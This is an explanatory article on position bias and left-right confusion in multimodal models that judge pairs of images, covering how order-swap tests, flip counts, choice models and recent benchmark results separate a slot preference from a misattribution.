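# Position bias and left-right confusion when multimodal models compare two images

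## What happens when a model is asked which of two images is better?

A multimodal language model takes in images as well as text. Developers often use one as a judge, giving it two candidate images and a question and having it write which image is better. They use these multimodal judges instead of human raters, who cost more and work more slowly.

Two errors, position bias and misattribution, can corrupt a model's verdict on which of two images is better. An image's slot is its place in the input (first or second, left or right, A or B). Position bias is any dependence of the verdict on the images' slots when their content is unchanged. If the model picks one slot more often than the images in it warrant, it has a slot preference. Misattribution is assigning a feature or a verdict to the wrong image. If the model swaps the two sides entirely, the error is called left-right confusion.

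### From two photographs to one letter

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) assembled 616 pairs of image edits and had several judges answer A, B or Tie. The two edits in each pair were made from the same photograph under the same instruction. Suppose the instruction is to remove a car parked outside a house. Two editing programs both remove the car, but one leaves clean road and the other leaves a grey smear where the wheels stood. Most people would pick the clean edit.

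A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so the photographs must first be converted into tokens too. In open models, a separate network called the vision encoder cuts each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts these lists into visual tokens that the language model can process. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, merges the lists from each two-by-two block of patches into one token. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of that size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to only 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each of these tokens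 covers a square 56 pixels wide, and a small smear might fill only a corner of one.

One option for the tester is to send the edits as separate images, which enter the model as a sequence, with the tokens of one edit followed by the tokens of the other and text around them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to its Claude models, recommends putting a short label before each image ("Image 1:", "Image 2:") and, in general, placing images before the text. The encoder processes each edit separately. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) altered one image given to Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the encoder's output for the other did not change. All comparison therefore happens inside the language model, where the tokens of the later image can use information from those of the earlier one.

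The other option is a composite, one picture with the two edits side by side. "Left" and "right" are then regions of a single image, and the encoder processes both edits at once. A composite can lose detail, because size limits usually apply to each picture. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) distinguishes models that resize every image to a fixed size, such as Gemma 3, from models whose token count grows with the area of the image, such as the older Qwen2-VL. Commercial models often fall between the two, shrinking only images that exceed a limit. OpenAI counts patches 32 pixels wide and, for GPT-6 Astra at "high" detail, shrinks any image that needs more than 2,500 of them. Each Claude token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and recent Claude models shrink any image with a side longer than 2,576 pixels. For two square edits 1,600 pixels wide, these rules give the following counts.

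| Model | Tokens or patches per edit, sent separately | Per edit, in a composite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 2,500 | 1,225 |
| Claude, high-resolution models | 3,364 | 2,116 |
| Qwen3-VL, by the formula alone | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The units differ between rows, so only changes within a row are meaningful. In three of the four cases, the composite loses much of each edit before any comparison starts, and a faint smear may be lost too.

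The model then writes its answer one token at a time, using scores it computes at each step for every token that could come next. The answer can take several forms. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes three for judges of text: the judge names the better candidate, grades each candidate so that the higher grade wins, or gives one number on a scale from strongly preferring the first to strongly preferring the second. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trained an image judge that writes two unequal whole-number grades from 1 to 10, and software picks the image with the higher grade. A tester with access to the model's token scores doesn't need a written answer. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) put two photographs in one prompt, began the answer with "The image with better quality is the", and compared the model's scores for the words "first" and "second".

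Whatever form the model's answer takes, it refers to an image's position. The evaluation program records which file was in each position and uses that record to match "A" to the clean edit or the smeared one. If the model compares the edits correctly but writes the wrong letter, the program counts a vote for the smeared edit.

### The two errors on this example

When a model compares a clean edit in slot A with a smeared edit in slot B, the right answer is A. If the edits are swapped, the right answer is B. A model that always chooses slot A is therefore right once and wrong once, and the smear affects neither answer. Real preferences are usually partial, and they can favor the second slot instead. In *Lost in Read-out*, a model with 0.8 billion parameters rarely named the first photograph.

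In misattribution, the judge notices a defect and applies a sensible standard but mixes up the two images. For example, it might write that image A has a grey smear on the road and that B is therefore better, when the smear is in B. It can also describe both images accurately and then give the wrong letter as its final answer. A judge that makes the same mix-up in both orders picks the smeared edit twice. Because its choices are consistent, an order swap (asking again with the two candidates' slots exchanged) cannot expose this error by itself.

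There is direct evidence that a model can make a comparison internally and still answer wrongly. Zhang showed models a marked shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in a second image was its exact copy. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state just before it answered identified the correct option for 64%. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to compare the images. Matching shapes is a narrower task than judging quality, though, so the gap may be a different size when models compare edits.

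Position bias and left-right confusion can also be mistaken for each other. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examined questions about where one object is relative to another in a single picture. Swapping the two objects in the question should reverse the answer, but in 64% to 93% of the models' left-right and up-down errors, the model gave the same relation both times. Part of this came from a preference for one word, which the models showed even when given a blank image. Some apparent left-right confusion is therefore a fixed answer, which is much more like position bias.

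### Earlier sightings

Models were mixing up the features of two images before today's multimodal models existed. For *Neural Naturalist* (2019), Forbes, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues collected 16,067 short paragraphs in which people described the differences between two photographs of birds, and trained a network to write such paragraphs. The network encoded each photograph, combined the two encodings, and produced sentences about "animal1" and "animal2". It sometimes described differences that weren't there, missed obvious ones, or swapped which features belonged to which animal. In one published example, it said the second bird had a black head, when it was the first bird that did. The researchers suspected that the swaps were a side effect of letting the network attend to both images at once, since it had "no explicit bookkeeping mechanism" to tie phrases to images.

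They did not count the swaps, but their human test penalized them. Annotators saw the two photographs in random order, read the network's paragraph and said which bird was animal 1. A correct majority decision scored 1, no decision scored 0, and labelling the birds backwards scored −1. For birds from different orders of the same class, the network averaged 0.55, against 1.00 for paragraphs written by people. For two birds of the same species it averaged −0.10, so its descriptions misled slightly more often than they helped, though each category held only twenty pairs and invented differences also lower the score. The problem persists. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out to test whether current models attach an attribute that is in the picture to the wrong one of several similar objects.

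Position bias became known through language models that judged text. In 2023, two groups, one led by Lianmin Zheng and the other by Peiyi Wang, reported that models asked to choose between two written answers tended to favour the answer in one position. Later that year, Li and colleagues formally stated the requirement that, for a question q and answers r₁ and r₂, the verdicts on (q, r₁, r₂) and (q, r₂, r₁) should pick the same answer. When asked only to name the better answer, GPT-4 met this requirement on 93% of pairs and Claude 2 on 28%. The form of the verdict also made a large difference. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 78% of pairs when it named a winner and on 39% when it graded both answers. These models are long out of date, but the finding is still relevant to image comparison because it shows that position bias can arise without images.

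### Two images, or two answers about one image

Research on "multimodal judges" covers two different tasks. In one, the judge assesses images, like the two edits of the street. In the other, it sees one photograph and a question, and assesses what other models wrote in reply. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) studies the simplest form of the second task, in which the judge grades a single written response from 1 to 10. It uses 1,804 test items to check whether a judge uses the picture at all, for instance by replacing it with a black one and seeing whether the grade falls.

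A judge that compares two written answers about one photograph can still prefer one slot or misread the photograph, but it cannot mix up two candidate images because there is only one. Large benchmarks often combine this task with comparing images. For example, Multimodal RewardBench 2, on which Kumar and colleagues tested their judge, has separate parts for generated images, edited images, conversations that mix text with pictures, and visual reasoning. An average over all four is weak evidence of how a judge handles two candidate images, and so are position-bias figures from studies that swapped only the texts.

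### Where the verdicts go

Huang and colleagues name three uses for judges of edited images: scoring benchmarks, selecting among outputs, and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores. Kumar and colleagues add filtering training data. The harm each error does depends on how the judge is used.

Suppose a benchmark compares two editing programs, and one makes the better edit on a share p of all pairs. The judge picks slot A regardless of content on a share b of pairs and judges the rest correctly. If the better program's edits are always in slot A, its measured win rate is b + (1 − b)p. If they are always in slot B, it is (1 − b)p. With p = 0.8 and b = 0.4, those rates are 88% and 48%, so the clearly better program falls behind when its edits are always in slot B. Shuffling the slots gives b/2 + (1 − b)p, here 68%, which restores the correct ranking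 but shrinks the gap between the two programs from 60 points to 36.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video editing benchmark, compared edits made by people with edits made by AI. The human edits won 55.6% of comparisons when they were in slot A and 20.2% when they were in slot B, so either side could have won if the benchmark had used only one order. The published figure, 37.9%, averages the two orders. The effect can be much smaller. *EditReward* (2025) reports that on GenAI-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 55.3% of pairs when the better edit was always on the left and on 50.2% when it was always on the right. GenAI-Bench shuffles the slots because of this effect.

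Shuffling does not correct misattribution, because the judge can still attribute one image's flaws to the other, whichever slots they occupy. If the judge mixes up the sides on a share m of pairs, a win rate of p becomes (1 − m)p + m(1 − p), or 74% for p = 0.8 and m = 0.1. The better program stays ahead as long as m is below one half and the mix-ups affect all programs equally. The second condition is doubtful, because a judge may not mix up the sides as often for smears as for wrong colours.

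Errors matter more when a judge selects between outputs, because its choices aren't averaged. Suppose an application generates two edits and shows the user the one the judge picked. If the judge strongly prefers one slot, the user receives whichever edit the application listed there. If the judge notices a smear in one edit but attributes it to the other, the user receives the smeared edit.

Suppose that in training the chosen edit earns +1 and the rejected one −1. If the slots are shuffled, a slot preference mostly adds noise. The generator cannot exploit the preference, because it does not control which slot its image gets, but it learns more slowly from the weaker signal. The noise can be heavy. Early in the training of their own judge, before they added a reward for consistency, Kumar and colleagues saw it choose A about twice as often as B, although the correct answers were evenly divided.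 Misattribution rewards the generator for the defect itself. If it occurs on a share m of pairs, the better edit earns 1 − 2m on average, which still favors the better edit while m is small. But if misattribution is concentrated on one kind of flaw and affects more than half of the pairs that show it, the average reward for the better edit in those pairs turns negative, and training pushes the generator to produce that flaw, such as smears on the road.

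## How can a test tell a preference for one slot from a mix-up of left and right?

The basic test is the order swap, which gives two verdicts on each pair. If the judge has to name a side and the tester knows which image is better, each pair has four possible outcomes: the judge picks the better image twice, the worse image twice, the left slot twice or the right slot twice. Pairs where the judge picks the same slot twice are flips, because it chose a different image each time.

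The question has to keep its meaning when the images swap places. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) used only questions whose answers do not depend on where the images are. "Which edit follows the instruction better?" meets this requirement, but "What changed between the first image and the second?" does not, because its answer depends on their order. When the two images are joined into one picture, the tester should swap the halves rather than mirror the whole picture, which would also reverse everything inside it, including any writing.

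The same design works when a model describes the images instead of judging them. Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed models 50 pairs of object photographs side by side, each pair in both arrangements, and asked for a description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with the left photograph 97% of the time, so the content of the photographs can explain very few of its choices about which to describe first.

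### Scoring the four outcomes

Let N be the number of pairs. C is the number on which the judge picks the better image in both orders, and W is the number on which it picks the worse image in both. L is the number on which it says "left" both times, and R is the number on which it says "right" both times. The usual measures can all be calculated from these counts, and the table gives them for three imaginary judges on 100 pairs. One always says "left", another compares the images correctly but always names the opposite side, and the third compares correctly but names the wrong side 20% of the time, independently in each order.

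| Measure | Formula | Always "left" | Always the opposite side | Wrong side 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better image twice | C | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Worse image twice | W | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| Left slot twice | L | 100 | 0 | 16 |
| Right slot twice | R | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Order consistency | (C + W) / N | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Slot-preference rate | (L − R) / N | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy, better image on the left | (C + L) / N | 100% | 0% | 80% |
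| Accuracy, better image on the right | (C + R) / N | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy over both orders | (2C + L + R) / 2N | 50% | 0% | 80% |

The judge that always says "left" has the same accuracy as one that guesses. They differ in the other rows, because a guesser's pairs would spread evenly over the four outcomes, with 50% order consistency and no slot preference.

The judge that always names the opposite side is perfectly consistent, so it looks flawless unless the tester knows which images are better and can see that its accuracy is 0%. A real model is more likely to make this mistake on only some pairs, such as those with faint smears. Those pairs are then counted in W, together with the pairs on which the judge overlooked a defect or has different taste from the human raters.

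The third judge has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of answering correctly in both orders and a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of answering wrongly in both. That leaves 32 flips per 100 pairs, split evenly between the slots. A judge that never mixes up the sides can produce the same counts if it misses the difference on 40% of viewings and guesses. Swapping the order therefore reveals a slot preference but not a systematic left-right confusion, and an occasional confusion looks like random error.

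Order consistency also doesn't show which slot the flips favor. If all 32 flips went to the left slot, consistency would still be 68% and overall accuracy 80%, but the judge would be right on 96% of pairs with the better image on the left and 64% with it on the right. A tester who reports only the gap between those two accuracies, which equals the slot-preference rate, leaves out how many pairs flipped. If every answer named a side, *EditReward*'s five-point gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash is compatible with flips on 5% of pairs or on nearly all of them.

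*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges of text, reports both kinds of figure. Its judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%, a slot preference of about 11 points. They kept the same verdict after the swap on only 64.8%. The remaining 16% presumably changed from a tie to a winner or from a winner to a tie. When ties are allowed, a tester has to decide how to count such cases. Huang and colleagues treat a tie as stable only if it remains a tie after the swap. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *LLMAdBench* and call any other outcome a swap error.

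### Telling flips from noise

Many judges draw their answers partly at random, so a verdict can change even when the input doesn't. To measure this repeat baseline, the tester asks the same question again with the images in the same order and divides the number of changed verdicts by N. Only the excess of flips over this baseline is evidence of position bias.

Suppose a judge picks its preferred image with probability p each time, regardless of slot. Its verdict then changes between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, whether or not the tester swaps the images. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares this with a judge of text that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q. After a swap, that judge's verdict flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A Gemma model flipped on 78.8% of pairs, too many for random choice that ignores the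 slots, and the second formula gives q ≈ 0.88. Below 50%, the flip rate alone cannot separate such noise from a slot preference. If ties are allowed as a third answer, noise alone could change up to two thirds of verdicts, so the repeat baseline matters even more.

Swapping the order can change far more verdicts than repeating the question. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, repeating the question changed at most 10.5% of verdicts, while swapping the edits changed up to 60.9%. For *MEDit-Bench*, three runs with the videos in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs. Noise on that scale cannot produce the 35-point change in win rate that followed swapping the videos.

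However, a low repeat baseline does not show that a judge is good. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out that a judge that always says "A" would agree with itself perfectly and be as biased as possible. They measured position bias as the distance of P(A), the share of verdicts for slot A, from one half. When a judge picks the same candidate in both orders, each slot gets one vote, so only flips can move P(A) away from one half. Without ties, this measure is half the absolute slot-preference rate. Among 16 judges of text, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat reliability above 0.95 but position bias of 0.192 and 0.125, respectively.

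The repeat baseline also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose the third judge in the table runs at temperature 0 and makes the same mix-up every time it gets the same input. Repeating a comparison would then never change the verdict, but swapping the images would still produce the 32 flips. These flips would count as position bias because the verdict depends on the arrangement, even though they favour neither slot. The tester should therefore use the same temperature for repeats and swaps, and check how the flips split between the two slots.

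A sign test does this by calculating how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way. For 32 flips, a split of 23 to 9 gives p ≈ 0.02, while 22 to 10 just misses the usual 5% threshold. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applied a sign test to whole questions instead of flips and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). A sample this small can reveal a strong preference but would often miss a moderate one.

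### Three measures from research on text judges

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, combined these ideas in three measures, which they applied to 15 judges of text.

Repetition stability (RS) is the share of repeats that give the most common answer to a question, averaged over N questions. If a judge answers question j a total of nⱼ times and gives its most common answer mⱼ times, then RS = (1/N) Σ mⱼ/nⱼ. Shi and colleagues asked each question three times at temperature 1. With two possible answers and three repeats, the lowest possible RS is two thirds, or about 0.67. The repeat baseline, which is the share of verdicts that change between two askings, is then exactly 2(1 − RS), so an RS of 0.96 gives a baseline of 8%.

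Position consistency is the same as order consistency. Preference fairness runs from −1, when the judge always picks the first slot, to 1, when it always picks the second. Its formula multiplies the number of second-slot flips by their share of all flips, subtracts the same product for first-slot flips, and rescales the result. In the table's notation, the score before rescaling is R²/(L + R) − L²/(L + R), which simplifies to R − L. For two candidates without ties, preference fairness is the slot-preference rate with its sign reversed.

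The measures are most useful together. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a repetition stability of 0.90, a position consistency of 0.23 and a preference fairness of 0.75. It mostly repeated its answers, but swapping the candidates changed about three quarters of its verdicts, nearly always in favour of the second slot. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency on the same tasks, 0.92, but Shi and colleagues treated this score as invalid because the model failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time. Position consistency should therefore be reported with the share of failed answers.

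### Separating the slot from the content

When a model's token scores are available, the tester can estimate how strongly the slot and the content each affect a verdict. A simple choice model is

logit P(left) = b + ad

where P(left) is the probability that the judge says "left", and the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The quality of the left image minus that of the right is d. The judge's sensitivity to quality is a, and b is its pull toward the left slot when the images are equally good.

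Swapping the images reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged, so the logits in the two orders are b + ad and b − ad. Half their sum is b, and half their difference is ad. Suppose the judge outputs "left" with probability 0.9 when the clean edit is on the left and 0.6 when the smeared edit is. The logits are 2.20 and 0.41, which gives b ≈ 1.30 and ad ≈ 0.90. Without its preference for the left slot, the judge would choose the clean edit about 71% of the time. Given two equally good edits, it would output "left" about 79% of the time.

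This judge's most likely answer is "left" in both orders, so two written verdicts would usually pick different images and hide its preference for the clean edit. In this model, the most likely answer is the same slot in both orders whenever |b| is greater than |ad|. Consistency should therefore improve as the images differ more in quality, a pattern Shi and colleagues found in the text judges they tested. A judge's consistency on easy pairs is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on close ones.

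With only one order, the tester would know that b + ad = 2.20 but could not tell a strong preference for the clean edit from a strong pull to the left. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this for an equivalent model, and show that a tie option does no harm because it cancels out of the odds between the two candidates. When a judge gives only written verdicts, the evidence has to build up over many swapped pairs. On 1,000 synthetic comparisons, their method estimated a slot effect of 0.01 for a judge built without bias and 1.40 for one built to favour the first slot. (Their slot effect is half of b.)

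Ai and colleagues estimate the pull toward one slot differently. They show people two versions of a text, in random order, that differ in where an advertisement appears, and ask several questions about each pair. For each question, they estimate one pull for all pairs with labelled advertisements and another for all pairs with unlabelled ones, along with the strength of each advertisement position. This doesn't require showing every pair in both orders, but it assumes that the pull is the same for all pairs fitted together, which can be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, the pull was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish but below 0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

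Experiments on human perception have long used the same logic. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) adapted one such method to AI models. The experimenter varies a stimulus in steps, forces a choice between two answers and finds the point at which both are equally likely. If that point is not where it should be, the subject is biased. With two images, the judge is equally likely to choose either when the right image is better by b/a. In the example, the right image's lead would have to be about 1.45 times the clean edit's lead over the smeared one to cancel the pull to the left.

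### Why the rate of mix-ups stays hidden

The choice model assumes that the judge always assigns the quality difference to the correct sides. Suppose instead that it reverses the sides with probability m, in either order. The probabilities of "left" become

(1 − m)F(b + ad) + mF(b − ad)

in the first order and

(1 − m)F(b − ad) + mF(b + ad)

in the second, where F turns a logit back into a probability. The tester observes two numbers but now has three unknowns: b, ad and m.

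The observed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 fit a judge that never mixes up the images and prefers the clean edit 71% of the time. They fit equally well if the judge mixes up the images 10% of the time and would otherwise prefer the clean edit 77% of the time (b ≈ 1.48, ad ≈ 1.23). They even fit a judge that prefers the smeared edit and nearly always mixes up the sides. More repeats would make the two observed probabilities more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Adding more pairs doesn't help by itself either, because each new pair has its own unknown quality difference. Zhang and colleagues likewise state that their proof requires position bias to be the judge's only bias.

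Assigning a defect to the wrong image can also look like a slot preference. If a model detects a smear but always assigns it to the right-hand image, it will answer "left" in both orders when asked which image is better. The tester can distinguish the two cases by asking which image is *worse*. A model that favours the word "left" will say "left" again, while one that assigns every defect to the right-hand image will say "right".

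### Controls that separate the two errors

The most direct control for misattribution is a question with a known answer, such as "Which image contains the red car?" when only one does. The correct answer doesn't depend on taste, and the tester can sort the responses into the same four outcomes. Naming the wrong image twice is strong evidence of a systematic mix-up, provided that the model detected the car. To check that it did, the tester can first ask whether either image contains a red car, and include pairs in which neither does. Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues (2020), in *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research*, describe the same division in experiments with people, between detection tasks (is it there?) and localization tasks (where is it?). A model that passes the detection task but fails the localization task has trouble assigning what it detects to the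 correct image.

A red car is much easier to spot than a smear, though, and a model may mix up left and right at different rates for the two. Known defects are closer to the real task. To check the models that verified their test images, Huang and colleagues made such defects by blurring the edited region or restoring it to the original photograph. Out of 93 examples of each, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 91 blurred edits and 88 fully restored ones, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 83 blurred edits but only 3 restored ones. If a tester asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between an edit and its restored copy, most errors would probably come from missing the defect, so they would be of little use for measuring left-right confusion.

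Identical images test for slot preference, because any verdict except a tie must come from something other than quality. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) used this control for judges of text. A Nemotron model returned a tie on only 42.3% of identical pairs and otherwise strongly favoured slot A. DeepSeek and Qwen models passed, with ties on 95.8% and 99.6%, but both leaned toward slot B when the candidates differed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a similar case, in which judges rated all identical answers as ties but showed order effects when one answer displayed citations. A judge can therefore pass this control and still have a position bias. Failing it can also be misleading if ties are not allowed. At temperature 0, even a tiny bias toward "left" would make the judge output "left" every time, so the tester needs the token scores to measure how strong the bias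 is.

When a model compares two images, replacing both with blank ones reveals its default answer, but not how much that default affects its choice when the images differ. Zhang (2026) used blank images in *Where the Image Sits*, a study of how moving an image within a prompt changes a model's answers. The study replaced each image with a plain grey one of the same size, so any position effect that remained had to come from the layout or the text.

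Labels need a separate control because in most tests the first image is always "A", so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the slot. The tester can call the first image "B" and the second "A", or use labels with no natural order. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tried two-character codes with a Qwen model that selected images from small pools, and the model still favoured the first image. It also did so when asked only to name its choice rather than rank all the images. In pools of four, with the usual letters and each image shown once in every position, the model chose the first image 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split.

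Finally, if the judge explains its verdict, a reviewer can check the explanation against the images. Each statement about an image may be true of that image, true only of the other one, or true of neither. A statement that is true only of the other image is direct evidence of misattribution. The reviewer should also check whether the letter the judge chose follows from its reasons.

Checking the judge's written observations in both orders separates errors that look alike in the verdicts. Suppose one edit has a smear and the other is clean. If the judge says the left image has the smear in both orders, it is assigning the defect to a fixed side and is right once by luck. If it blames the clean edit both times, it is consistently mixing up the two images. Finding such a mistake is stronger evidence than finding none, because a model may leave out the observation that decided its verdict.

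## How strongly do current models favour one slot?

Some models are barely affected by slot, others choose almost entirely by it, and the same model can behave quite differently on two tasks. Huang and colleagues published the best-controlled measurements in October 2026. They tested the same judges of image edits both with the image order swapped and with the original comparison repeated unchanged, using temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus had the highest reversal rates in both tests, at 60.9% after a swap and 10.5% on repetition. The steadiest judge had a reversal rate of 1.0% on repetition.

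| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | No winner named, original order | Agreement with people when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9% | 16.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6% | 7.3% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6% | 2.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 5.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 35.2% | 1.9% | 49.9% |

Qwen3.5 Plus changed its verdict on 64.8% of pairs, slightly more than the 60.9% it reversed. The difference presumably comes from verdicts that moved to or from a tie. A sixth judge, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, showed a similar gap when comparisons were repeated, reversing 1.2% of its verdicts and changing 2.2%. It reversed 45.5% of its verdicts when the edits were swapped.

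These results show how often verdicts changed, but not which slot the models favoured. Random answers cannot explain Qwen3.5 Plus's 60.9%, so image position must have determined many of its verdicts, but the model could have favoured slot A for some photographs and slot B for others.

Even when Qwen3.5 Plus chose the same edit in both orders, human raters agreed with it only 36.7% of the time, compared with 83% to 93% for the other four judges and 50% for random guessing. Either the judge systematically swapped the two sides on some pairs, or its preferences were opposed to the raters'. The audit has no control that separates these two explanations.

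How stable a judge was under other distractions did not predict how stable it was under the swap. When the five judges graded one edit at a time, Gemini 3.5 Flash's grades were the least stable under irrelevant changes such as an added sticker, yet it was the most stable under the swap. Kimi K2.5's grades were the most stable under irrelevant changes, but it ranked third under the swap.

### Graphic designs, with no tie allowed

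In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) showed six open models 4,320 pairs of AI-generated designs, such as posters and logos, in both orders. For each pair, the model had to say whether A or B was better on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. It could not choose a tie, even when uncertain. Five professional designers had compared the same designs, and their majority counted as the right answer.

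| Model | Flips | Agreement with designers, pairs without a flip | Agreement with designers, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |

The last column gives half credit for each flip. The models always output their most likely answer, so random sampling cannot explain the flips. Zhu and colleagues report that the models that flipped more also defaulted to slot A more often.

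Oddly, the models that flipped most tended to agree best with the designers on the pairs they didn't flip. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between position bias and perception. Under the choice model in the previous section, a simpler explanation is that the pairs a strongly biased judge still decides consistently are mostly easy ones.

The Qwen3-VL results fit that explanation. The 32-billion-parameter model was consistent on 54% of pairs, compared with 23% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Its rate of consistent right answers was 16 percentage points higher, but its rate of consistent wrong answers was also 15 points higher. The larger model therefore did little better than guessing on the extra pairs it judged consistently, so its overall agreement with the designers barely rose.

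Many of these pairs have no obvious winner. The designers split three to two on 47% of them, and individual designers matched the panel's majority 74% of the time on average. A high flip rate is therefore less damning here than on pairs where people agree.

Flip rates also varied with the question. All six models flipped least when asked for an overall preference based on the brief's style. Qwen3-VL-32B flipped on 28% of those pairs, but on 66% when asked which design had the colours the brief requested. Each criterion had its own set of briefs, so some of this difference may come from the designs. Still, colour accuracy can be checked, so heavy position bias is not limited to questions of taste.

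### Interfaces with a known winner

WiserUI-Bench contains 300 pairs of interface images with winners from A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a page to different users and record which version leads more of them to act as intended. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye et al., 2026) reports three figures for each model: its accuracy with the winner shown first, its accuracy with the winner shown second, and the share of pairs it got right in both orders.

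GPT-5 picked the winning design on 33.9% of pairs when the winner came first, on 89.8% when it came second, and on 31.1% in both orders. These figures are enough to calculate all four outcomes of an order swap. GPT-5 was right only when the winner came first on 33.9 − 31.1 = 2.8% of pairs, which means it picked the first slot both times. By the same subtraction, it picked the second slot both times on 58.7%. On the remaining 7.4%, it picked the losing design both times. The table applies this calculation to all eight models that Bougie and colleagues tested with a plain prompt, assuming that every answer named one of the two designs.

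| Model | Winner twice | Loser twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 | 31.1% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 13.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 31.0% | 15.9% | 2.7% | 50.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 34.6% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10.4% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 71.1% |
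| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.8% | 15.8% | 43.7% | 29.8% |

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 have a slot preference of about 56 points toward the second design. For o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, it is 81 points. InternVL-2.5-38B flipped on 47% of pairs, but its flips were split almost equally between the two slots. There is no repeat baseline for this task, so much of InternVL's instability could be noise. But about 95% of GPT-5's flips favoured the second slot, which noise could not plausibly produce.

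Flips also limit how accurate a judge can be. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a study of text judges, points out that when a judge flips on a pair, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Swapping the order therefore does not lower accuracy in itself. But GPT-5 flipped on 62% of pairs, so its accuracy over both orders could average at most 69%, and its actual average was 62%.

Bougie and colleagues also report results for GPT-5 with multi-agent debate, in which several instances of a model argue before giving a verdict. Its slot preference fell from 56 points to 16, and the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 31% to 41%. Its average accuracy stayed at 62% because the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, from 7% to 17%.

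The paper's figures for PerceptUI, its own trained system, cannot all be correct if they describe the same set of verdicts. With 62.1% accuracy in one order and 86.4% in the other, PerceptUI must be right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs, but the paper reports 44.3%. The figures for the eight models in the table do not have this inconsistency.

### Product images and the price of a slot

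Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models to recommend one of two products to a customer and reply "Left" or "Right". Most trials used only text, and in 14,976 of these GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time. Each product came first equally often, so the first slot was chosen about 13 percentage points more often than the second. In a separate run, the researchers showed both product cards, with photographs, side by side in one screenshot. When the prices were equal, the model (apparently GPT-4o, the study's default) chose the first card every time.

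That contrast exaggerates the effect of the screenshot. In most of the text trials, one product had an extra selling point, such as a sentence about its popularity. When Buecheler and colleagues removed these extras and made the prices equal, the first card won almost every time in text as well.

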